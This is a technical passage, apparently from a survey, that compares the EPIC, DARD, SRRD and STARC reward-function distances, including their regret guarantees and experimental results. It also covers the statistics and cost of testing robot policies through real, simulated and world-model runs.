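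When the agent occasionally jumped to a random cell, every transition could in principle appear in the recording. As coverage rose, the SRRD distance approached 0 soonest, followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% no matter how many runs were recorded. SRRD did far better than the other two in this case, and EPIC did hardly better than correlating the raw rewards without removing any shaping. SRRD's advantage depends on the rewards differing by shaping. With random noise up to five times the size of the rewards, all the methods did about as badly as the raw correlation.

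The researchers also tried fitting a regression to the recorded rewards and using it to predict the missing ones. This helped when the reward was a polynomial of the agent's coordinates but made results worse when the reward was irregular. The predictions bring back the problem that Wulfe and colleagues found in EPIC, since they are again guesses about transitions outside the data.

SRRD did much worse in another experiment. On a 15×15 grid, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared shaped samples of a single reward that adversarial IRL had learned. The distance should again have been 0, but SRRD gave 0.58, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.33, even when the samples included every move the agent could make. With recordings from four different policies, SRRD gave 0.56 to 0.64, and EPIC and DARD gave 0.63 to 0.70. The researchers treat 0.58 as the benchmark and discuss how far the policies depart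 from it. But the benchmark itself should worry someone checking a corrected reward, because relying on SRRD would have led them to reject a correct one.

A test made up entirely of equivalent rewards also can't show whether a distance detects errors, because a formula that always returned 0 would pass it. Nyanhongo and colleagues' other main experiment used rewards that differed. They inferred reward functions from the recorded behaviour of several agents or assigned them by hand. They then used each distance to identify which agent a reward belonged to, based on the most similar rewards with known owners. They tested four kinds of reward in seven settings, including grids, the strategy game StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 cases and than DARD in 24. On the grid with handwritten rewards, it identified the correct agent 75.8%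 of the time, compared with 69.3% for EPIC and 70.0% for DARD. The gains were largest for handwritten rewards, to which the researchers had added shaping.

Neither experiment involved training a policy on one reward and measuring its return under the other, so the results don't show whether a smaller SRRD distance means a robot that performs better. SRRD has a regret bound like EPIC's, but it is twice as large.

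That assumption isn't safe for any of these distances. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports EPIC distances for rewards that language models wrote and revised over five rounds, on 14 simulated control tasks. The rewards were clearly related to each benchmark's reference reward. On ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, their distance from it was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. But within a task, distance had almost no rank correlation with a policy's score (−0.08 on these tasks and +0.08 on the other four). Revising the rewards usually didn't bring them closer to the reference either. On the robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose in 10.

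There are several possible reasons. The researchers measured distance only for the best reward of each round, which leaves out most of the bad ones. They also took the transitions from a competent policy, so errors that would mislead a policy early in training had little effect on the distance. And a reward can be close to the reference but hard to learn from. Whatever the reason, the EPIC distance did not help choose among rewards that were all roughly right.

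### What the three distances cost

The amount of computation each distance requires depends mainly on how many times it evaluates the reward. N_V is the number of transitions in the comparison, and N_M is the number of state-action samples used to compute the averages. For DARD, N_A is the number of actions the evaluator tries in each state, and N_T is the number of next states per action.

| Distance | Evaluations grow in proportion to | Example from the researchers |
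|---|---|---|
| EPIC | N_V × N_M | 32,768 × 32,768 ≈ 1.07 billion |
| DARD | N_V × N_A² × N_T² | 100,000 × 64² × 1² ≈ 410 million |
| SRRD | N_V × N_M² | 100 × 100² = 1 million |

Nyanhongo and colleagues give a slightly higher computational complexity for EPIC, the larger of N_V × N_M and N_M², because they also compute the constant at the end of its formula. Gleave and colleagues leave out this constant because it doesn't affect the correlation. Nyanhongo and colleagues also implement DARD with samples from the recording instead of a transition model, so it has the same complexity as SRRD.

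In practice, DARD took no more computation than EPIC, despite its squared term. It averages over a small neighbourhood, so 64 actions were enough in Bouncing Balls and 16 in Reacher. With 16 actions, the count drops to about 26 million. DARD also needs predicted next states, about 13 million in Bouncing Balls. These are quick to compute with a simple formula for the balls' motion, but slower with a full physics simulator.

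SRRD takes little computation only with small samples. With 4,096 samples in each batch, N_V × N_M² is about 69 billion reward evaluations, compared with 17 million for EPIC. The actual number is lower when the recording has gaps, because a missing transition has no reward to look up. Training one policy in Bouncing Balls took 8 million steps, with one reward evaluation each. Retraining therefore needs fewer reward evaluations than DARD, but each step has to happen in the environment, and on a real robot a bad step can break something.

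## Random environments: how closely STARC distances track regret

Two rewards can rank every policy in the same order and still be far apart under EPIC or DARD. Skalse and colleagues wanted a distance that is small exactly when optimising one reward in place of the other causes little regret. They built a family of such distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC). Each STARC distance is defined for one environment's transition dynamics and discount.

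### Moving reward between next states

STARC distances are unaffected by S'-redistribution, as well as by shaping and scale. S'-redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes without changing their average. Suppose a robot steps forward on a wet floor. It reaches the tile ahead with probability 0.8 and slides onto the tile beside it with probability 0.2. One reward function gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 0 for the tile ahead and 5 for the slide. The average is 1 in both cases, since 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1, so every policy has the same expected return under both reward functions. The robot can't choose whether it slides, though someone reading the second reward function might conclude that it should.

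Formally, R₁ and R₂ differ by S'-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

E[R₁(s, a, S')] = E[R₂(s, a, S')],

where the dynamics determine the random next state S'. An outcome with probability zero drops out of the average, so the reward for an impossible transition can take any value.

Skalse and colleagues rely on a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of shaping, S'-redistribution and positive scaling turns one reward into the other. EPIC and DARD remove differences due to shaping and scale, but not those due to S'-redistribution.

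### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC distance starts by putting each reward in a canonical form that removes both shaping and S'-redistribution. The most practical formula for this is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')].

Here π is any fixed policy, the same one for every reward, and V^π(s) is its average return from s under R. Averaging over S' removes redistribution. Shaping with a potential Φ adds γΦ(S') − Φ(s) to the reward, but it also lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) and V^π(S') by Φ(S'). The value terms therefore add Φ(s) − γΦ(S'), which cancels the shaping. The result is the gain or loss from taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of the action.

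In the example with states A, B and C, the true rewards for entering them are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1. A policy that moves at random earns an average of 1 per step under either reward, so with γ = 0.9 its value is 10 in every state. The canonical reward for entering state x is R(x) − 10 + 9 = R(x) − 1. The canonical rewards are therefore 1, 0 and −1 for the true reward and 1, −1 and 0 for the learned one.

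The next step divides each canonical reward by its size, measured by a norm. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, the L2 norm takes the square root of the summed squares, and the L∞ norm takes the largest absolute value. A canonical reward of zero stays as it is, so the distance is always defined. The last step measures the gap between the two results, again with a norm. With L2 in both steps and the result halved, the distance runs from 0 to 1. The three-state example then gives 0.5, the same as EPIC under uniform coverage.

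When A is blocked, the distance changes to 1. The random policy then moves only between B and C, and the canonical rewards become (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are opposites. With EPIC, the evaluator would have to remove A from the coverage distribution to get this result.

### Policies as points, rewards as directions

Skalse and colleagues also give a geometric picture. A policy's occupancy measure is a list with one number for each transition, which is the discounted probability that the policy makes that transition, summed over all time steps. Multiplying each number by the reward for its transition and adding the results gives the policy's average return. The occupancy measures of all possible policies fill a polytope, a flat-sided solid in many dimensions. A reward function is a direction across this solid, and its best policy lies at the point furthest in that direction.

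In the three-state example, only the shares of discounted steps that enter A, B and C matter, so the solid reduces to a triangle. Each corner is the policy that always enters one of the three states. The two canonical rewards are arrows in the plane of the triangle, at 60 degrees to each other. Corner A is the furthest point along both arrows, so the two rewards have the same best policy. Blocking A leaves only the edge between B and C, along which one reward increases towards B and the other towards C.

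The STARC distance essentially measures the angle between the arrows. When the angle is wider, a move across the solid that looks harmless under the learned reward can reduce the true return by more.

### Soundness and completeness

A distance d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for any rewards R₁ and R₂ and any policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

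Suppose a policy π₂ scores at least as well as π₁ under R₂. Replacing π₁ with π₂ then loses at most U times the distance, as a share of the full range of returns under R₁, so a small distance rules out a large loss.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for any two rewards, at least one replacement of this kind loses

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂).

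A large distance then always means that some replacement loses a lot of reward. The definition also requires the distance between two rewards to be zero if, under each reward, all policies score the same.

Both definitions cover every pair of policies, including mediocre ones. With A open, the best policy under the learned reward has no regret. But a policy that enters A or B with equal probability at every step earns 15 under the true reward and 10 under the learned one, while staying in C also earns 10 under the learned reward but 0 under the true one. Replacing the first policy with the second therefore loses 15 of the 20 points available, with no change under the learned reward. The distance of 0.5 reflects this fault in the learned reward, which a fully trained policy would not show.

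Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete. Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret across arbitrary environments. The two claims are compatible because a STARC distance applies to one environment and concerns the worst replacement. If the agent moves to a random state regardless of its action, every reward that depends only on states has a canonical form of zero, so all such rewards are at distance 0 from one another.

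The theorem proves that U exists, but a tester also needs to know its size. For one STARC distance, which normalises by the range of returns and measures with L∞, following the proof gives U = 2/(1 − γ). In the three-state example, U is 20 and this distance is 0.05, so the theorem guarantees only that a replacement loses at most 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is all of the available return. This bound rules nothing out, but it is much closer to the true worst case of 0.75 than EPIC's bound, which was about 930 in an environment where regret can't exceed 20. With γ = 0.95, this distance has to fall below 0.025 before the guarantee rules anything out.

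Any two sound and complete distances d₁ and d₂ for the same environment agree up to constant factors, meaning that there are positive numbers ℓ and u such that ℓd₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ ud₁ for every pair of rewards. So they are zero for the same pairs, and when one approaches zero, the other does too. In a 2025 summary of the paper, Skalse concludes that nobody can improve on STARC distances without giving up some of these properties. But constant factors can still reverse the order of two candidate rewards. If ℓ is 0.5 and u is 1.5, candidates at 0.2 and 0.3 under d₁ could be at 0.3 and 0.2 under d₂.

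### Why EPIC and DARD lack these guarantees

EPIC has a regret bound but is not sound, because its bound scales with the size of the reward function, and soundness requires a bound that scales with the range of returns. S'-redistribution can make a reward function large without widening that range.

Suppose an agent goes left or right at each step, and either way a coin toss decides whether it lands in state H or T. Two rewards both give 1 for H and −1 for T. R₁ also adds 0.01 for going left and subtracts 0.01 for going right, and R₂ does the reverse. With uniform sampling, the two canonical rewards have a correlation of 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is 0.01. But the best policy under R₂, always going right, is the worst under R₁. VAL averages out the coin toss and leaves only the terms for left and right, which are exactly opposite in the two rewards, so the STARC distance is 1. EPIC's bound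 still holds, because the loss is only 0.02 per step while typical rewards are about 1. The general proof likewise shrinks a reward and its negative, then adds S'-redistribution to both until the shared part dominates.

Measuring the loss as a share of the available return makes sense for most learned rewards, because they have no natural unit. But if the true reward is an amount of money, a loss of 0.02 per step may not be worth correcting, and EPIC's small distance would be the more useful result.

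EPIC isn't complete either. Suppose only one action in one state is ever rewarded. R₁ gives 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.5 if it moves to a particular neighbouring state, and R₂ swaps the two values. Under any dynamics, both rewards rank policies by how often and how early they take that action in that state, yet their EPIC distance is above zero.

The counterexample for DARD has three states and two actions. Whichever action the agent takes, it moves from s₁ to s₂, from s₂ to s₃ and from s₃ back to s₁. Two reward functions give 0 for each of these moves. For impossible moves, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the opposite. Every policy gets zero reward under both functions, so they are equivalent, but the DARD distance between them is positive.

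This example depends on the coverage distribution. Skalse and colleagues draw the two states of each covered transition independently, so the comparison includes impossible moves. If the transitions came from rollouts, as in Wulfe and colleagues' experiments, every canonical reward on this circuit would be zero and DARD would be undefined. The weakness extends beyond this example, though, because DARD's last term includes impossible moves. Because of that term, DARD's canonical form also need not be a shaped copy of the original reward, and applying the formula twice can give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a regret bound for DARD.

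### 49,152 pairs of rewards

To test how well the distances track regret in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 small environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For each state and action, they drew a random number for every possible next state, effectively ruled out the states with numbers below 1, and turned the remaining numbers into probabilities. About one number in six is 1 or more, so a typical action can lead to about five states.

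They then made each reward by drawing a random value for each of the 4,096 combinations of state, action and next state, and scaled, shifted, shaped or thinned out some of the rewards. Two rewards made this way are almost always unrelated, so to get similar ones too, they moved from one reward to the other in 16 equal steps and compared the starting reward with the reward at each step. With 16 such pairs in each environment, this produced 49,152 comparisons.

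To measure regret, the researchers used value iteration, an algorithm for finding the best policy in a small environment, and also found the worst policy for each reward. They estimated returns from 32 episodes, one from each starting state. For each pair of rewards, they calculated how much return is lost under one reward by following the best policy for the other, and divided that loss by the gap between the best and worst policies' returns. They then swapped the two rewards, repeated the calculation and averaged the results.

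The researchers call this figure "rollout regret" and count it among the experiment's 223 measures. The other 222 are distances, which are scored by their correlation with rollout regret. Rollout regret itself has no score in the results because its correlation would be 1 by definition. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether distances are better than test runs. It treats the result of a nearly ideal rollout test as the truth. In that test, the tester knows both rewards exactly and policy training never fails.

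The table gives correlations with regret for distances that include the normalisation step. "Best" and "worst" refer to the choice of norms.

| Canonical form | L2 in both steps | L1 in both steps | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
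| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

VAL tracked regret more closely than EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms that the researchers tried. With L2 in both steps, the STARC distance accounts for 73% of the variation in regret and EPIC for 61%. STARC is also much less sensitive than EPIC to a poor choice of norms.

STARC's lead shrinks when the other methods use norms that weight each transition by its probability. DARD then reaches 0.861, slightly above STARC with L2. The highest score, 0.876, comes from a distance that removes only shaping and so isn't a STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that these norms have much the same effect as removing S'-redistribution, since they give impossible transitions no weight and unlikely ones very little. Anyone already using EPIC or DARD could get much of the improvement by switching to such a norm, provided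 they know the transition probabilities.

The design also favours STARC. Each next state has its own random reward, so most of the values that EPIC compares can't affect behaviour. Handwritten rewards are seldom this random, although a network's outputs on impossible transitions might be. The 16 steps from one reward to the other probably raise every correlation too, because regret and almost any distance tend to grow along the way. Even without a canonical form, the correlation reached 0.633. The experiment included no rewards learned from data.

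Among STARC distances, the correlation with regret ranged from 0.707 to 0.873, so the constant factors that the theory leaves open make a practical difference. Even the best STARC distance leaves about a quarter of the variation in regret unexplained. Some of this may be noise from the 32 episodes, and some may arise because regret here involves only the best policies, while a STARC distance also reflects errors in the ranking of worse ones.

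### Estimated distances in Reacher

In a continuous environment, the evaluator has to estimate the value function. Skalse and colleagues estimated it for the Reacher robot arm by training a neural network to predict the returns of a random policy under each reward. They compared the true reward with four handwritten alternatives, using L2 without halving the result, so the scale runs from 0 to 2.

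| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a less important second target | 1.26 | not known |
| Random | 1.38 | about 1.41 if unrelated |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The estimated distances are in the expected order, but the one for the shaped copy is far too high. The researchers attribute this to the calculation adding up absolute values, so that noise can only increase the distance. That doesn't explain the last row, where the estimate is too low. Errors in the value networks could explain both rows. If the errors for two rewards are unrelated, they make the canonical forms of equivalent rewards look less alike and those of opposite rewards look less opposed, which moves both distances towards 1.41.

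A tester who obtained 0.90 for a corrected reward could not tell whether the reward was perfect or moderately wrong. As a precaution, the tester could shape the reference reward at random and estimate its distance from the original. The exact distance is 0, so the result shows how much of any other estimate may be error. EPIC in PointMass and DARD in a modified Reacher both gave almost exactly 0 for equivalent rewards. Skalse and colleagues also describe a reward that matches the true one on possible transitions and is random elsewhere. STARC should handle this case well, but they report no distance for it.

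### Is it cheaper than training a policy?

Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC brings back much of the work that a direct comparison is meant to avoid. Computing a value function takes many rounds of updates, which they note can require about as much computation as learning a policy. They call this "somewhat contradictory" and leave value functions out of their own method. They also describe STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD as marginal.

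The STARC paper argues that its distances are practical because any fixed policy works, including one that acts at random. The evaluator never has to improve the policy and needs only samples from the environment, not its transition probabilities.

In a small table of states, the objection is largely right. Evaluating a random policy means repeatedly averaging over the actions in each state, whereas value iteration takes the maximum over the same actions. Each round takes about the same work, and value iteration produces the best policy, from which the tester could compute regret directly. In larger environments, a fixed policy has advantages because it doesn't have to find a distant goal, and one set of recorded transitions can serve for every candidate reward. On a physical robot, the policy could be an existing cautious controller. But unlike with EPIC, each new reward still needs its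 own value function, and a poor one can ruin the distance, as the Reacher estimates show.

Skalse and colleagues also suggest computing the values in a separate environment designed to make the computation easy. This works for shaping, which cancels in any environment. It generally fails for S'-redistribution if the two environments have different dynamics, because a change that averages to zero in one can alter the values in the other.

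### When the dynamics change

A STARC distance of 0 guarantees the same ranking of policies only under the dynamics and discount used to compute it. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing it with the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how badly a reward learned under one set of dynamics can fail under another.

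They considered methods that infer a reward from behaviour. Behaviour usually doesn't reveal S'-redistribution, since moving reward between next states gives the demonstrator no reason to act differently. They proved that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones even slightly in a single state, rewards that fit the behaviour equally well can be as much as 1 apart in the new environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

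Their example is a grid whose edges wrap round. On a slippery floor, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work in the same way. On a dry floor it moves exactly as intended. The following values fit their description:

| Where the agent ends up | R₁ | R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Directly right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
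| Directly left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns 1 on average under both rewards, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. The STARC distance is 0, and no demonstration on this floor can distinguish the two rewards. On the dry floor, R₁ rewards going right and R₂ rewards going left, so the distance is 1.

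Very small changes can do the same damage if the redistributed rewards are large. Suppose the robot that slides with probability 0.2 receives an extra −2,000 for reaching the tile ahead and 8,000 for sliding. These rewards average to zero, but if the probability of sliding rises to 0.201, they add 10 to the average reward for the step. Changing the discount has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 100 in one state adds 90 for entering that state and −100 for leaving it a step later, which cancel because 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. If the robot then plans with γ = 0.99, each such visit adds 90 − 0.99 × 100 = −9.

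These are worst cases, and a reward network is unlikely to learn values as extreme as 8,000 and −2,000 for the outcomes of a single step. Skalse and Abate discuss restricting the analysis to simple or sparse rewards, which may allow better guarantees. Without such a restriction, a small STARC distance in the training environment gives no guarantee for a new environment, however similar the two are.

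STARC distances have also allowed researchers to prove results about learning methods without running them. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in a method's assumptions about how people's behaviour follows from their preferences can lead to very large errors in the learned reward. One result covers people who behave slightly differently from how the method expects. Its proof uses rewards close to zero everywhere, which Skalse and Abate acknowledge real people are unlikely to have. Another result, which doesn't depend on such rewards, covers methods that interpret behaviour using slightly wrong transition probabilities. Even then, the learned reward isn't guaranteed to be within a STARC distance of 0.5 of the true one.

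EPIC's guarantee is weaker in any one environment but carries over to others. Under full coverage, rewards at an EPIC distance of 0 differ only by shaping and scale, so they rank policies identically under all dynamics with the same discount. A tester who expects particular changes to the environment can instead compute a STARC distance for each one, for example getting 0.5 with A open and 1 with A blocked. This requires samples and a value function for every environment, and the tester still has to think of blocking A, as with rollouts.

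## How many test runs a clean record requires

A tester who has thought of blocking A still has to decide how many times to run the policy. In the three-state example, one run with A blocked is enough because nothing in the example is random. But a real robot may put a cup down safely nine times and knock it over on the tenth.

### The arithmetic

If a policy fails independently in each run with probability p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n such runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the p at which this chance is 5%. This limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

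| Runs, all without failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

To show that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. Even a policy that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure.

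Comparing two policies, such as one trained before a correction and one trained after it, also takes many runs. If their success rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs per policy is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 runs per policy. Distinguishing 85% from 90% takes about 680.

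These limits apply only to the distribution of situations that the tester sampled. Three thousand clean runs with A open are no evidence about what happens when A is blocked. A set of 3,000 runs has a 95% chance of including at least one with A blocked if A is blocked at random in one run out of 1,000.

Repeated runs of the same situation provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Suppose a tester runs a robot ten times from each of five starting positions, and the position alone determines whether it fails. The 50 runs then count as five independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 45% instead of 5.8%.

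### 1,800 runs on real robots

Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute (2025) carried out 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation for *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They tested whether a policy does better on a task if it has first trained on hundreds of others. The study shows how much work careful test runs take, but its policies imitate human demonstrations and use no learned reward, so it doesn't show how much work is needed to test one.

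The eight real tasks ranged from turning a mug upright to coring and slicing an apple. Each policy had 50 runs per task and condition, and 200 in simulation. For each real run, an evaluator arranged the objects to match a reference image laid over the camera view. The evaluator then ran every policy from that arrangement in random order, without knowing which policy was running.

Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real runs, including some from earlier rounds, and found a discrepancy of 2.3% in the recorded successes. This hardly matters when success rates are around 50%. But in a 3,000-run test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same error rate would mean about 70 wrong labels, far more than the three failures expected at that rate.

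On their project page, Barreiros and colleagues note that 50 runs usually leave a confidence interval 20 to 30 percentage points wide, and they warn that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. On five long tasks new to the pretrained policies, the difference in success rate was statistically significant for only two, while the difference in the share of steps completed was significant for four.

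After the runs, the team discovered that a coding error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the real runs would have cost too much, so they checked the error's effect in a smaller simulated experiment. It was small under normal conditions, but the policy trained on correctly scaled data did better when conditions changed. Someone who corrects a reward faces the same choice each time, between repeating the real runs and checking in simulation, because the old runs tested a policy trained on the old reward.

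Each of the study's confidence intervals also describes only one trained policy. Training again on the same data could produce a better or worse policy. Barreiros and colleagues did not measure this variation because doing so would have been very expensive. The variation matters more when testing a reward, because the tester wants to know how well policies trained on it tend to perform. Suppose those policies succeed 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between policies. Running one policy 200 times estimates that average with a standard error of about 10 points. Running ten policies 20 times each reduces the error to about 4 points, but requires ten rounds of training.

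### Stopping early

A tester can save runs by stopping as soon as the result is clear. Applying an ordinary significance test after every run produces too many false positives, because each test is another chance to find a difference by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP to avoid this. The tester chooses a maximum number of runs in advance, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% chance of a false positive evenly over them. For each step, it calculates which pairs of success counts are extreme enough to justify stopping.

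STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests. The saving over a fixed number of runs depends on how different the policies are. In a towel-folding task, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs, and STEP would have stopped after 19 to 23 runs of each, depending on the maximum chosen. The towel runs came from only five starting positions, so the result is less certain for other positions. When two policies put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 runs, no test reached a decision. If those were the true rates, a tester would have to allow for 500 runs per policy.

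Partial credit saves more. In Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Success*, a test called N-SCORE keeps a running total of evidence X, which starts at 1. After each pair of runs, it updates the total:

X becomes X × [1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)].

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1, set using earlier runs. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check X after every run, and stop and conclude that the new policy is better once X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough to reach 20.

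Snyder and colleagues applied this to part of the Toyota data. On five real tasks, N-SCORE with partial credit would have used 286 runs instead of 500, while STEP with plain success or failure would have used 376. In simulation, the numbers were 598 and 1,280 instead of 2,000. In the apple task, success alone didn't separate the policies in 50 runs each, but partial credit did in 29. Partial credit has a drawback as a check on a learned reward, though, because somebody has to write the scoring rule, and it may leave out the same side effects as the reward.

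Choosing among several policies requires more runs because there are more pairs to compare, 21 for seven policies. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of error equally among the pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) instead reassigns a pair's share to the undecided pairs once that pair is settled, which saved up to half the runs. Even so, after 5,106 real runs of seven policies, it had identified only the two worst. The other five, with average scores from 0.40 to 0.46, remained tied. The benchmark's own method ranked all seven, but the ranking changed when it used about half the runs.

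A tester can stop testing early only to reject a policy after it fails. A policy with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of completing its first 1,000 runs without a failure, so a tester who accepted it at that point would often be wrong.

### Searching for failures

A tester can search for situations in which the policy is likely to fail instead of drawing them at random. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The median humanoid policy fell once in 110,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a random test needs about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one fall, which is more than the researchers used to train the policy.

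The search uses a neural network trained to predict failures from data recorded while the policy was still learning, when its weaker versions failed more often. The search draws 1,000 tracks for the car, or 10,000 starting poses for the humanoid, and runs the policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk, repeating this until the policy fails.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to the first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
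| Episodes to the first failure, search | 5 | 33 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Episodes to estimate the failure rate, search | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five policies. The other two give the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence. For this estimate, the tester runs risky situations more often than they normally occur and reduces their weight in proportion. If a starting pose is 50 times as common in the test as it normally is, a fall from that pose counts as one fiftieth of a fall.

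Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, which reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. It took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall. For one of the five policies, none of these poses caused a fall, although the policy still fell from others. Checking a corrected robot only in the situations where people corrected it could likewise miss failures in other situations.

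A search that finds no failures doesn't give the 3/n guarantee. The predictor may have rated the dangerous situations as safe, in which case the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. The method assumes that weaker versions of a policy fail in ways related to how the final version fails. This is reasonable for falling over, which becomes rarer with training. Failures caused by a wrong reward may become more common, because a policy heads for something like the false reward in Gleave and colleagues' maze only after it has learned to reach it. A predictor trained on earlier versions could miss these failures.

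### Simulators and learned world models

Simulated runs can easily be repeated thousands of times, but their results may not match reality. On two tasks in the Toyota study, every policy succeeded more often on the real robot than in simulation. In the first, which involved a mug, the simulator was probably ending runs too soon, since cutting the real runs off after the same length of time gave a similarly low success rate. Barreiros and colleagues had not yet explained the difference in the second, which was to put a kiwi in the centre of a table.

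A newer approach replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. In *RoboWorld* (2026), eight policies acted inside such a model, and a language model scored the resulting videos. The scores correlated at 0.989 with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which many laboratories test policies on real robots. The runs took 100 hours of computing in total on one type of graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies and 540 runs. That test was easier because the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and the policy didn't have to react to the predicted images.

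Other results are less impressive. In *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026), pretrained world models underestimated the policies' success, and the correlation reached 0.87 after further training on real data. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), adding supervision on the state of the scene raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885, but one of the four tasks barely improved. Badithela and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 for folding a towel but only 0.05 for six RoboArena policies. The real scores of those six were all between 0.35 and 0.46, and such small differences are hard to reproduce. Policies trained on successive versions of a reward may be just as similar.

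A high correlation also doesn't mean that the failure rate is right. If three policies really succeed 75%, 85% and 95% of the time and a world model predicts 95%, 97% and 99%, the correlation is 1, but the model misses four out of five failures. *SimFoundry* (2026) adds a measure that penalises ranking policies in the wrong order, but the model in this example would get a perfect score on that too.

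*DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator and found that the baseline models often showed a completed task after a failed grasp. Based on the line fitted to their results, a policy that always fails would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The paper's new model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still far too large to confirm a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

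Badithela and colleagues rank policies using real runs, and use simulated results only to decide how to divide the error allowance among pairs of policies. A bad world model therefore can't invalidate the ranking, but even a good one saves few real runs. In the towel task, using simulated results reduced the number of real runs from 204 to 195.

### Every new reward needs a new policy

Whenever someone changes the reward, the tester has to train a new policy and start counting clean runs from zero. Uesato and colleagues took 8 hours to train one humanoid policy on 32 processors and a graphics card. At that rate, training three policies for each of five versions of a reward would take 120 hours if done one after another. An EPIC comparison takes seconds, but it requires a reference reward.

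Testing several versions also gives a bad reward function more chances to pass. Suppose five versions each lead to a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, and the tester accepts the first to complete 3,000 clean runs. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, the tester has to limit each version's chance to about 1%, which requires about 4,600 clean runs. A policy that fails frequently adds few runs to the total number of tests, since one that fails in 1% of runs lasts only about 100 runs on average.

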